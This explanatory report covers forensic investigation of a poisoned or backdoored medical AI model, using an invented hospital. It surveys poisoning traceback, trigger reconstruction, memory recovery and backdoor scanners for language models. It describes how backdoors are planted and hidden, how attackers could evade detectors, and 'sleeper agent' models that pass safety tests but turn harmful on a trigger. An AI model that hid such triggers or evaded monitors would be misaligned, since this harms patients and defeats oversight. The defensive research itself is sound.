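Suppose the invented hospital retrains its model every month, and the replay test had pointed to the model file. The original version recommends surgery for 150 of the 500 stored cases, and the current one, version 24, recommends it for 240. The investigator can find where the trouble began by bisection, repeatedly testing the middle version and discarding the half that can't contain the change.

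She first decides what counts as bad, say more than 170 surgery recommendations. She then runs the cases through each version with the same library and feature pipeline, so that only the weights differ:

| Version tested | Surgery recommendations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 158 | Good, so look later |
| 18 | 196 | Bad, so look earlier |
| 15 | 176 | Bad, so look earlier |
| 13 | 162 | Good, so look later |
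| 14 | 168 | Good, so version 15 is the first bad one |

Five tests are enough to search 24 versions by bisection. But the poisoning started before version 15, where the count first passed 170. Version 12 was already slightly above the original 150. With a small classifier, it is easy to run all 24 versions, 12,000 predictions in total, and see where the count starts to rise. Bisection is more useful when each test takes a lot of work, for instance because surgeons have to review the recommendations.

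Bisection can also fail if the count rises and falls. An attacker might stop for six months while clean records undo some of the damage, and bisection could then miss the first attack.

### From altered records to accounts

If the count first rises in version 10, the investigator compares the training data for versions 9 and 10, then repeats the comparison for each later version. She looks for new records, missing records and old records with changed values. An old record whose treatment has changed from observation to surgery deserves particular attention, because the record of a treatment given two years ago shouldn't change.

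This requires a reliable copy of each dataset. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), Stokes, England and Kane proposed a signed manifest for every dataset, containing a hash of the whole file or, for large files, of each fixed-length chunk. Chunk hashes show roughly where a file changed. But inserting one record near the top of a table shifts everything below it and changes all the later hashes, so one hash per record would be more useful for patient data.

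The next step is to check the suspect records against documents the attacker probably couldn't edit, such as the operating theatre schedule, the anaesthetist's notes or the bill. If the training data lists microsurgery for a patient who was never in the theatre, the label is false.

The database's edit log may then show which account changed each label. Suppose the investigator finds 600 false labels, and 520 of them came from an account that makes 8% of all edits. If false labels were spread evenly across edits, she would expect about 48 from that account. This is a strong lead, but it doesn't establish who made the changes. Someone may have stolen the account's password, and automatic imports often record every change under one service account.

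In another of Abtahi's scenarios, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Account logs would be little help, because the false histories would come from doctors who believed them or from AI tools that write up consultations. Abtahi estimates that the attack would cost $20,000 to $200,000 but has low confidence in the scenario, which has no known precedent. Poisoning a surgery classifier this way would also be laborious, because the paid patients would need convincing scans.

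Looking for coordinated patterns across patients also raises privacy questions. Abtahi notes that American and European law both allow some such analysis for security, but that many institutions avoid it because of the compliance risk.

### Retraining without the suspect records

False labels can be present in the data without having caused the harm. To test whether they did, the investigator retrains the model without the suspect records and replays the 500 cases.

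A drop in surgery recommendations is to be expected even if the suspect records are honest, because deleting any large set of surgery records will make a model recommend surgery less often. So she needs a control, in which she deletes the same number of genuine surgery records. The results might look like this:

| Training data | Surgery recommendations in 500 cases |
|---|---|
| All records | 240 |
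| Without 600 genuine surgery records | 215 |
| Without the 600 suspect records | 161 |
| With the 600 suspect labels corrected | 154 |

The suspect records account for far more of the excess than a loss of surgery labels alone would. Correcting the labels is a better test than deleting the records, because it keeps the same patients in the data. If training involves randomness, she should repeat each run several times and report the range.

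A retraining that changes nothing is harder to interpret. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) points out that current attacks depend on a critical mass of poisoned samples. An investigator who removes only half of the poison may still see the harmful advice, because the other half is enough to cause it. If two people each submitted enough false records to cause the advice, removing each person's records one at a time would make both look innocent.

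An investigation may reduce the effect of poisoning without finding every attacker. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024; presented at NeurIPS in 2025) describes an image-classification experiment in which the researchers identified malicious participants in shared training and retrained the model without them. The attack's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%. They had chosen the case in which their method missed the largest share of the attackers.

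### Algorithms that trace poison

If the hospital has no old datasets to compare, or the false records look plausible, an investigator can start from a harmed patient's case and look for the training records that pushed the model towards recommending the surgery. Researchers call this poisoning traceback.

Shan and colleagues developed the first method to identify poisoned records accurately. Their algorithm groups training records that have similar effects on the model's weights, then makes the model approximately "unlearn" one group at a time. If the model still gives the bad answer, the algorithm treats that group as clean and discards it, then divides the remaining records and repeats. In tests on images and malware, over 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned, and it found over 96.8% of the poisoned records. At that precision, up to 16 of every 1,000 flagged records would be clean,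 which matters if each one leads to a named employee.

More recent methods compare gradients. A record's gradient is a list with one number for each weight, showing how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error on that record. If two records have similar gradients, a training step that fits one of them better will usually fit the other better too. A method called TracIn adds this up over training:

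TracIn(z, ẑ) = Σ_t η_t ⟨∇ℓ(θ_t; z), ∇ℓ(θ_t; ẑ)⟩

Here z is a training record, and ẑ is the harmed patient's case with the wrong recommendation as its label. θ_t are the weights saved at step t, and η_t is the learning rate, which set how far the training program moved the weights at that step. ℓ is the model's error, ∇ℓ is its gradient, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two gradients number by number and adding the results.

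Suppose a model has two weights and the harmful case has the gradient (2, 1). A record with the gradient (1.8, 1.1) gives 2 × 1.8 + 1 × 1.1 = 4.7, so training on it pushed the model towards the bad advice. A record with the gradient (−1, 0.5) gives −1.5, so training on it pushed the model away from that advice.

A record with unusually large gradients can dominate this score. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, therefore divide by the lengths of the two gradients, so that only their directions count:

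I(z, ẑ) = Σ_t η_t ⟨∇ℓ(θ_t; z), ∇ℓ(θ_t; ẑ)⟩ / (‖∇ℓ(θ_t; z)‖ ‖∇ℓ(θ_t; ẑ)‖)

In the example, the two records now score 0.996 and −0.6 before multiplication by the learning rate. To find malicious contributors, such as one hospital in a group, UTrace averages the highest scores among each contributor's records. Averaging all the scores would hide a few poisoned records among thousands of honest ones. In the image tests, averaging the top 32 worked well.

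Rose and colleagues tested UTrace with ten contributors, of whom one to four were malicious. They set the threshold for an accusation so that it would produce false alarms only 0.1% of the time on ordinary errors. These are the shares of malicious contributors it caught in the main image tests:

| Attack | One malicious contributor | Four malicious contributors |
|---|---|---|
| False labels plus a trigger | 99.8% | 95.5% |
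| False labels for one subgroup | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Correct labels, altered images, one chosen target | 50.0% | 0% |
| Correct labels, altered images, a trigger | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The subgroup attack is closest to the surgery case, and three quarters of the attackers escaped detection when four worked together. UTrace still ranked the malicious contributors near the top of its list in those tests, so it could help an investigator decide whose records to check first, though a low score shouldn't rule anyone out.

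Rose and colleagues also tested UTrace on a malware classifier that reads a table of 2,351 numbers for each program. This kind of data resembles a patient record more than photographs do. In one backdoor attack, UTrace caught 98.4% of the malicious contributors, compared with 5.9% for a method based on unlearning. That attack used a trigger, so the result may not apply to a slow shift in ordinary recommendations.

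For federated learning, Jia and colleagues replaced the gradient of each record with the update each participant sent to the server. This measure could wrongly flag an honest participant, because a specialist hospital that operates on most of its patients would push a shared model towards surgery, just as an attacker would. The team therefore calculated a second score from an unrelated input. An honest surgical centre's updates should push the model towards surgery on that input too, while an attacker's should mainly affect the targeted cases.

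In image tests with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, the first score alone wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the honest participants. Using both scores eliminated these errors. Across all five datasets, the full method wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of honest participants and missed at most 12.5% of malicious ones. It did worse against weak attacks. When malicious participants attacked in only a fifth of the rounds on average, it missed 35% of them, although the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. That low success rate is less reassuring in medicine, where an attacker may want to harm only a few patients.

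All these methods assume that the starting case is genuine, but Rose and colleagues note that somebody could submit a misleading case to frame a contributor. The investigator should run the trace on several independently confirmed cases and check whether the same records keep appearing.

Gradient methods don't apply directly to models made of decision trees. But these models are often quick to train, so the investigator can leave out one clinic or one month of data at a time and retrain, instead of approximating the effect of removing it.

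*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a system that looks for the training examples behind malicious suggestions from AI programming tools. It doesn't use gradients, because companies that run large models usually don't keep them. Instead, a language model summarises the harmful behaviour, a search finds similar training examples, and a language model judges whether each example does the same thing. In the main tests, most attacks used only 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean ones. The team reports consistently high accuracy. A hospital could easily adapt the search step by listing the training patients most similar to each harmed patient and checking their labels, though similarity alone wouldn't show that a record had influenced the model.

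### What the hospital must have kept

| Test | Records needed from before the incident |
|---|---|
| Bisection | Every deployed model version, with its date |
| Comparing training data | A snapshot, or one hash per record, for each training run |
| Tracing changes to accounts | An edit log with the old value, new value, time and account |
| Retraining | The full training data, code, settings and random seeds |
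| Clustering and pruning | The full training data, the training pipeline, and the exact input and output of a harmful case |
| Gradient comparison | Weights and learning rates from several points in training, and either the training data or stored gradients |
| Tracing participants in federated learning | The shared model and each participant's update from selected rounds |

The trace needs little storage. Jia and colleagues needed 3 to 22 gigabytes per experiment, with 40 to 100 participants. Rose and colleagues shrink gradients by keeping only those from the last layers and compressing them with a random projection, which approximately preserves the comparisons between them. A contributor can then delete its patients' records after training, as privacy rules may require, and the investigator can still run the trace.

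A hospital that keeps only its latest model and dataset can't do most of this. Old backups may fill some of the gaps. Reversing the changes in the edit log one at a time can also help rebuild an earlier dataset.

### Honest causes of the same slope

The algorithms find influential records, but they can't distinguish a lie from a mistake, and an honest coding error can be as influential as a deliberately false label. Suppose a clinic hires a new clerk who mistakenly enters every surgical consultation as an operation. The number of false surgery labels grows each month, and the model drifts towards surgery just as it would under attack. Every test comes out positive even though nobody intended any harm. Bisection finds the right month, the log leads to one account, and retraining without the clerk's false records removes the harm.

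The pattern of the errors can help distinguish a clerk's mistake from deliberate tampering. The clerk would miscode nearly every consultation, whatever the patient's age or tumour size. Somebody targeting older patients would alter their records and leave similar records of younger patients alone. Edits made at night just before each month's data export would also be suspicious, as would labels changed before the export and restored afterwards. A written instruction telling the clerk which code to use would be good evidence of a mistake.

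The model may also learn the wrong lesson from accurate labels. If a surgeon who operates more readily than colleagues joins the hospital and takes on more patients each month, the model will learn that surgeon's habits, and every record will match the theatre schedule. Abtahi gives a real example of bias that arose without an attacker: a formula for estimating kidney function that took race into account delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until it was removed in 2022. A model trained on those decisions would have learned to repeat the delay.

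Feedback from the model's own advice can also produce a slope. Abtahi describes a feedback loop in AI tools that write medical notes and then learn from them. To test for feedback, the investigator can retrain the model using only patients whom doctors treated without seeing its advice. If the excess disappears, feedback is a likely cause. However, those patients may come from an earlier period or a different clinic, so she should match them to the other patients by age and tumour size. An attacker can also benefit from feedback, since a few false labels may be enough to start the loop.

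### Poisoned document stores

Some medical assistants are language models that search a store of documents before they answer. An attacker can change their advice without altering their weights by adding a false guideline to the store. The effect can begin suddenly, with the next question that retrieves the guideline, and end when somebody deletes it.

The investigator needs a log of which passages the system retrieved for each answer. She can then ask the same question with and without the suspect passage, several times each because the answers may vary. Gao and colleagues cite recent methods that trace bad answers to poisoned entries in the retrieved text. She should also examine the raw file, because a person reading the page may not see everything the system reads. NYU Langone reports that its researchers showed an attacker could hide fake medical articles in a website's invisible code.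 They were studying training data, but a retrieval store that copies web pages could take in the same hidden text.

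## Did the model carry a dormant backdoor?

An investigator may find that nothing changed before the harm began. The model file still matches its approved hash, the libraries, pipeline and training data are unchanged, and a replay shows no difference between versions. In that case, the approved model may have contained a backdoor from the start, a possibility Edwards and colleagues include among their malicious hypotheses.

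Such a model can behave well for months because it learned ordinary medicine from clean records and, from a few poisoned ones, an exception that applies only when the trigger is present. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, shows that the exception can have little effect on the model's accuracy when the trigger is absent. Tamang trained small neural networks to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays, after adding a white square to 1% of the training images and giving them all the same label. When new X-rays contained the square, the networks gave that label 98.9% of the time. On ordinary X-rays they were right 86.9% of the time, compared with 86.6% for networks trained without poison, so a hospital that checked accuracy only on ordinary images would not have found the backdoor.

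A trigger for the surgery system could take several forms:

| Trigger | Why the acceptance test misses it | What starts the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A patient attribute, such as the code of one referring clinic | No test patient came from that clinic | The clinic starts sending patients |
| A mark on a scan | The test scans don't have it | Somebody adds the mark, or a new scanner prints a similar one |
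| A phrase in a referral letter | No test letter contains it | Somebody writes it |
| A date | All the test cases are older | The date arrives |

A trigger can look ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier experiments with "sleeper agents", language models that behave helpfully and pass standard safety tests but turn harmful when, for instance, their instructions give a particular year as the current one.

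A model can react only to the inputs it receives, so the investigator can rule out some triggers by reading the list of features. For example, a classifier that receives twelve numbers about a patient can't respond to a phrase in a letter. If one of the twelve depends on the date, she should rerun some old cases with today's date, because an ordinary replay uses the stored dates, which wouldn't trigger a backdoor set to activate later.

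### What the harmed patients share

The first step is to compare harmed patients with unharmed ones and look for a feature that is common among the harmed patients but rare among the others. Suppose a panel of surgeons finds nine patients for whom the model's recommendation of microsurgery was clearly wrong. Seven came from one clinic, which sent only 5% of the other patients. If the clinic had nothing to do with the errors, the chance of at least seven of the nine coming from it would be about 1 in 39 million.

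That figure overstates the evidence if the investigator checked 1,000 attributes before finding this one. Correcting for all 1,000 changes it to about one in 39,000, which is still strong evidence. But a trigger may require two attributes together, and 1,000 attributes make nearly 500,000 pairs. If she had searched every pair, a pattern this strong could appear by chance about 1% of the time.

She should also find the nine patients by comparing the model's advice with the panel's across the whole prediction log rather than relying on complaints, which may come mostly from one diligent clinic.

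Next, she takes the records of 100 patients whom both the panel and the model would leave under observation, changes only the clinic code, and reruns the model. If it now recommends microsurgery for 96 of them, the code causes the bad advice. If it does so for only two, the code is probably associated with some other cause, such as the clinic's scanner or an unusually frail group of patients. She should also put the usual code into the seven harmed patients' records and see whether the advice returns to normal.

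Codes that the model has never seen are worth trying. If they all have the same effect, the software probably handles unknown codes badly, which would explain the effect without an attacker.

A trigger can work reliably even if nobody planted it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on a multi-year programme by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, to detect backdoors, also called Trojans. The programme found that models often develop similar weaknesses on their own by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these "natural Trojans" much like planted ones. A surgery model might have learned to associate a clinic's code with surgery because, during the training period, that clinic sent only patients who had already chosen an operation. The experiment with the clinic code would then succeed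 even though nobody had tampered with anything.

### Reconstructing a trigger

If the harmed patients have nothing obvious in common, the investigator can try to compute the trigger from the model. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced an early and influential way to do this for image classifiers. Its example is a face-recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture.

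The method takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to that class. In a clean model, it usually takes a lot of repainting to turn every traffic sign into a speed limit. In a model with a backdoor, a small patch may be enough for the attacker's chosen class. For a class t, the search minimises

Σ_x ℓ(t, f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ)) + λ‖m‖₁

Here x is an ordinary image, f is the model and ℓ measures how far its answer is from t. The mask m has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of that pixel to replace, and Δ holds the replacement values. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The last term adds up the mask to measure the trigger's size, and λ sets how strongly the search penalizes large triggers.

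The investigator then checks whether one class has an unusually small trigger. Suppose a model has seven classes and the search finds triggers of 14, 58, 60, 62, 65, 67 and 70 pixels. The median is 62. The distances from it are 48, 4, 2, 0, 3, 5 and 8, and their median is 4. Each class's outlier index is its distance divided by 1.4826 times that second median, which is 5.9 here. (The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations.) The class with the 14-pixel trigger scores 8.1, and no other class exceeds 1.4. The usual threshold is 2, so the method flags only that class.

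### Why three treatments are too few

The index hardly works for the surgery model, which has only three classes and so only three trigger sizes. The median is the middle size, and the median distance from it is the smaller of the two gaps on either side. The index therefore flags the smallest trigger whenever the gap below the median is at least about three times the gap above it, however large or small the triggers are.

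Suppose a backdoored model has trigger sizes of 14 for microsurgery, 40 for radiosurgery and 66 for observation. The gaps between neighbouring sizes are both 26, so microsurgery scores 0.67 and passes the test. A clean model with sizes of 40, 60 and 62 has gaps of 20 and 2, so its smallest trigger scores 6.7 and fails. If the three sizes in clean models were drawn uniformly at random from some range, the test would flag about one clean model in four.

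A small input change that alters the model's output is also more suspicious with images than with patient records. In a patient record, changing one feature, tumour size, from 9 mm to 29 mm may rightly change the advice from observation to surgery.

A surgery classifier is small enough to search directly for a backdoor trigger. Surgeons can first list the features that should have little or no effect on the choice of treatment. The investigator then varies these in ordinary cases and looks for sudden changes in the advice. With 40 features and 20 test values for each, there are 312,000 combinations of two features. Trying each one on 100 patients takes about 31 million predictions, or under an hour at 10,000 a second. Combinations of three features would take about nine days, and each further feature multiplies the work again, so the search would miss a trigger that needs five particular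 values at once.

If the model consists of decision trees, she can also read its branches. A branch deserves a closer look if it leads to microsurgery under an odd condition and few genuine patients follow it, though it might come from a handful of unusual but real patients rather than a backdoor.

### Recovering a running model from memory

These tests need the model that gave the advice. If a system keeps learning while it runs, its current weights may exist only in memory, and a stored file would be out of date.

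Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, built a tool called AiP that reconstructs a neural network from copies of a computer's memory:

1. AiP finds the running Python program and goes through the record of objects that Python uses to clear out unused memory. Among these it looks for the model, and reads the names, shapes and order of its layers.
2. It searches for the block of weights that belongs to each layer. These blocks are often in the graphics processor's memory, where they are just long runs of numbers with no labels. AiP works out where each one starts from addresses stored in main memory, and rejects leftovers that the program has already released.
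3. It copies the weights into an empty model of the same structure on the investigator's own machine, where she can test it freely.

The team tested AiP on 30 models, covering five network designs in three versions each of PyTorch and TensorFlow. The largest had about 94.6 million weights. AiP recovered every weight, and each rebuilt model had the same accuracy as the original. Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours, but no PyTorch model took more than 11 minutes. AiP can also recover the last input the model held in memory, which for the surgery system might be one patient's features.

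To show why recovery matters, the team simulated an investigation of a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. They took two clean sign-recognition networks and kept training them on new batches of images. In the poisoned runs, 6%, 10% or 16% of the images carried a trigger that made the network classify them as speed limit signs. The trigger was a patch, a pattern, a few pixels or a watermark. The team then resumed training on clean images before copying the memory.

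One imagined investigator could only send images to the car's model and see its outputs, so he used a black-box test called AEVA. The other recovered the model with AiP and ran Neural Cleanse on it.

| | AEVA, black-box | Neural Cleanse on the recovered model |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned runs in which it found the attacked class | 0 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Clean runs with a false alarm | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
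| Extra, innocent classes flagged in poisoned runs | 0 | 4 |
| Time per poisoned run | 41 to 58 hours | 82 to 96 minutes |

(The paper's text reports 32 backdoors found, but its detailed results list 24 poisoned runs and eight clean ones.) The white-box test is still much faster even with six hours added for the slowest recovery. The four wrongly flagged classes had larger triggers than the speed limit class, so the team could recognise them as false positives. With real evidence, an investigator would have to make that judgement without knowing beforehand which classes, if any, had a backdoor.

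The triggers worked on 56% of images on average, but the rate ranged from 1.3% to 99.6% across runs. Neural Cleanse's perfect score includes the 1.3% run, where it may have flagged the speed limit class because of some side effect of the poisoned training. A backdoor that works once in 77 attempts would be a poor explanation for a crash, so an investigator who reports a backdoor should also report how often it works. AEVA was the only black-box test in the comparison, so its result doesn't show that every black-box test would fail.

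A second experiment followed two networks through ten snapshots taken five minutes apart. The team added poisoned images from the fifth snapshot to the eighth. By the fifth, the trigger's success rate had risen from almost zero to about 98% in one network and 100% in the other, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. Training on clean images for the last two snapshots did not remove the backdoor. A system that learns online can therefore acquire a backdoor within minutes, and a monthly accuracy check would not reveal it.

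AiP works only if the model is a neural network in an ordinary, undisguised framework, so a surgery model made of decision trees would need a different tool. The investigator also needs a complete copy of memory, taken while the program is running. Protected areas of a processor can prevent that, and a very determined attacker could interfere by rewriting the graphics driver. To use AiP with a framework it doesn't yet support, someone must first describe how that framework arranges its data in memory.

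### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

An investigator testing a model needs to know how a normal one would behave. In *Towards AI forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2023) studied this for systems that are "malicious by design", meaning that somebody trained, built or altered them to do harm. They assumed the investigator can read a network's internal values from memory but doesn't have its source code or original training data.

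In one of their scenarios, a delivery drone should drop parcels on a landing pad, and an attacker wants it to drop one on a person. Everyday photographs of 100 kinds of object stood in for the drone's camera images. The attacker could tamper with the training data in two ways. One was to replace the images that should cause a drop with images of the target. The other was to keep the proper images and add the target's. Schneider and Breitinger trained 30 networks under each condition and 30 clean ones:

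| Training data | Error over all images | Error on images that should cause a drop | Attacker's images that caused a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44% | 40% | 1% |
| Proper images replaced | 44% | 99% | 60% |
| Attacker's images added | 44% | 42% | 57% |

The tampering affected only 1% of the training data, so it doesn't show up in overall error. Replacing images is easy to detect by checking the error for each class, because the drone no longer recognises its landing pad. Adding images instead avoids this problem, and the drone drops the parcel on the target nearly as often. It still does its proper job about as well as a clean drone, so comparing the two on proper images finds nothing wrong. A surgery model poisoned with added examples would likewise recommend microsurgery both for the patients who need it and for those the attacker chose.

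To catch an addition, the investigator has to find inputs that cause the action but shouldn't. Schneider and Breitinger did this in two steps, first sorting groups of unlabelled images by how readily the network linked them with the action. Out of 97 possible classes, the action's median rank was 2 for images resembling proper landing pads, 4 for images resembling the attacker's target and 12 for unrelated images. The ranks varied widely between networks, so the order could easily be wrong in a single case.

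They then looked inside the network to separate the landing pads from the targets. Images resembling landing pads should activate many of the same internal features as known landing pads, while the attacker's images should lead to the same decision through different features. In the earlier version, *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020), images resembling landing pads shared an average of 2.14 of these features with known examples, and the attacker's images shared 0.10. The journal version swaps the labels on these two numbers, which looks like a mistake because it contradicts the reasoning behind the method.

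The second scenario shows why a clean reference model matters. A drone films a football match, and somebody has trained it to attack a player with a certain shirt number. The investigator groups the network's internal features, looks at the six images that activate each group most strongly, and treats a group as suspicious if all six show the victim's number. When the drone's proper job was only to follow the referee, clean networks scored 0% on this measure in their top layers and malicious ones 5%. When the job also involved telling players apart by number, the scores were 0.4% and 1.3%. That difference was statistically significant, but an investigator with only the suspect network couldn't have told whether 1.3% was unusually high.

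The referring clinic should not affect the surgery model's recommendations, so a strong internal response to one clinic would be suspicious by itself. But even a normal model would respond to age, so the investigator would need a clean model, trained for the same job on data she trusts, to show that the surgery model handles patients over 75 abnormally.

Schneider and Breitinger also tested whether an investigator can tell that her test data lacks something the network learned to recognise. This is similar to the main worry about backdoors, which is that the trigger is something nobody thought to test. Their method is too unstable to rely on, because it gave the right answer between 13% and 100% of the time, depending on the network, the dataset and a threshold that the investigator must choose.

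An attacker could also hide by training the model briefly on a few malicious examples, so that it does harm only occasionally. Schneider and Breitinger expect such a model to be much harder to detect. The 2020 version of their paper adds that an attacker might reset the system to its original state after the crime, but doesn't settle how anyone would notice.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

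Testing cannot detect some backdoors, however good the tools. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved this with two constructions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

The first uses digital signatures. The attacker's model checks whether fine details of the input, such as the last decimal places of its numbers, form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as a model without the backdoor. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the attacker's private key, so a tester who only submits cases and reads the answers has no practical way to find one where the two models differ. An attacker can add this kind of backdoor to any model, but someone who inspects the model's internals might notice the part that checks signatures.

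The second construction hides the backdoor even from an investigator who has the weights, the structure and the training data. It applies to certain learning methods that first transform the input using randomly chosen numbers and then learn from the result. The attacker runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the numbers that are supposed to be random.

Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve, as much of modern cryptography does. They also assume that the attacker trained the model or controlled the randomness in its training, which fits a dishonest vendor better than a hospital technician who slips in false records. The white-box proof covers only particular learning methods, so it doesn't show that every backdoor in an ordinary neural network or a set of decision trees is undetectable.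 Most attackers would probably use something cruder.

"Undetectable" here also applies only to a tester who has never seen a triggered input, whereas the hospital's investigator has the harmed patients' records. If the signature is in the decimals, she can replay a harmed patient's exact features, reproduce the harmful advice, then change a meaningless digit and see the advice return to normal. That would be strong evidence of a backdoor, but the test requires a log that stores every number exactly as the model received it, and many logs round the numbers. This kind of backdoor also requires somebody to alter each victim's data, so the database's edit log may be more useful evidence than the model.

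### Detection in medical images

An investigator who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples instead of the trigger. Two established methods do this using the network's internal values for each training image.

Spectral signatures look for examples that stand out in one direction. For each class, the method finds the direction v in which the internal values vary most, then gives image i the score

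s_i = ((a_i − ā) · v)²

where a_i is the list of internal values for that image and ā is the average for the class. Poisoned images tend to score high because the network reaches its answer for them in a different way. The other method, activation clustering, splits each class into two groups and treats a small second group as suspicious.

Tamang combined the two into one score and tested it on the poisoned X-rays. The score ranked a poisoned image above a clean one at least 99.6% of the time, whether 1%, 5% or 10% of the images were poisoned. Clustering alone raised no false alarms in five runs on clean X-ray data.

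The same tool failed on everyday photographs when 10% of the data was poisoned. The combined score was little better than chance, at 54.5%, and clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. A setting in the clustering method probably explains this. The method does not flag a second group that makes up more than 35% of its class, because even a clean class can split into two halves. Each class of photographs was a tenth of the data, so relabelling another tenth into one class made half of that class poisoned. With 5% poison the share was a third, and clustering still caught 96% of the poisoned photographs. An attacker with access to enough of the training data could therefore escape this detector by adding more poison.

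The X-ray result is encouraging but comes from an easy test. The images were 28 pixels wide and the trigger was a bright square in the corner.

Reese and colleagues describe work on the more common case, where a buyer has only the finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when there are clean and backdoored models to compare with, but it becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion, the approach of Neural Cleanse, needs far more computing and was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions. Detectors that worked on one type of AI often failed on another, and adapting them took substantial work, so a hospital can't assume that a scanner with good results on photographs will work on a table of patient features.

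Investigators who find a backdoor may not be able to remove it. The programme's methods reduced the threat, but nobody could be certain that a repaired model had no backdoor left. A hospital that finds a backdoor should stop using the model and train a new one on data it trusts.

### Scanners for language models

Some hospitals take advice from language models instead of classifiers, and most recent backdoor research is about language models. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

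Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on three signs. First, backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and the right prompt can make them repeat fragments, sometimes including the trigger. Second, when the trigger is present, the model concentrates on it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output varies much less. Third, incomplete or corrupted versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner needn't find the exact wording. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by these signs.

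*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a true false-alarm rate as high as 21% would still be compatible with this result. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, so the results don't cover the largest models.

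Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A harmful medical assistant would more likely write a different, plausible recommendation for each patient. The scanner was also tested on six models with a more varied task, writing insecure code, and it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them.

Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model will leak its own trigger, using a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. A medical trigger such as "the patient sounds anxious about waiting" would have no fixed wording to leak.

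A scanner may also return a trigger that works but isn't the one the attacker planted. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words the researchers had never used in the attack also produced the harmful responses. Such triggers make a backdoor easier to find, but they weaken any argument that a phrase identifies who planted it, because the phrase may be an accident of training.

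*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to read part of a backdoor's trigger from the weights without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked candidate in the whole vocabulary was a piece of the trigger. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty designed to defeat the method. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each model, but no longer overall, and the problem remains unsolved. The perfect score on ordinary backdoors is therefore weak evidence that the method would work against an attacker who knows about it.

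Even if the model has a backdoor, it may have no separate malicious part to find. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with harmless backdoors that make them switch from English to another language. Earlier work on the same models had found that the triggers use the parts that normally handle language, and that disabling these parts also damages ordinary abilities. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, but an investigator usually doesn't.

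A hospital can also monitor a model's answers while it is in use. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor that compares the meaning of each answer with that of normal answers and regularly asks control questions with known answers. The monitor classified 92.5% of responses correctly with no false alarms, but the test was small and used only one backdoored model. If that model was typical, the monitor might catch a backdoor at the first harmful answer, before several patients have had the wrong operation.

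## Did a library update or a data-pipeline change break the model?

In the replay test at the invented hospital, restoring the old feature pipeline removed 88 of the 90 extra surgery recommendations, and restoring the old model file removed two. The advice can change even when the weights don't, because it also depends on the pipeline, the library and the rule that turns a score into a treatment. Edwards and colleagues suggest that if the model in use matches the stored original, the investigator should look for other causes, such as a library update.

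### Rounding differences and the traces they leave

A computer stores most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the answer. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't hold 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first, as in (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1, gives 1. A neural network may do millions of additions for each case, and *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) explains that the hardware influences their order. The effect is usually far smaller than in this example.

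Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, used these differences as evidence. They ran three image classifiers on nine machines with the same version of TensorFlow, a library for neural networks. For each classifier, the machines fell into at least four groups, which mostly followed processor generations. Machines in the same group gave outputs identical to the last bit. An investigator could use this to check whether a logged score came from the server that supposedly produced it. Changing the processor mattered more than updating the library, since every TensorFlow version they tried from 1.1.15 onwards gave equivalent results.

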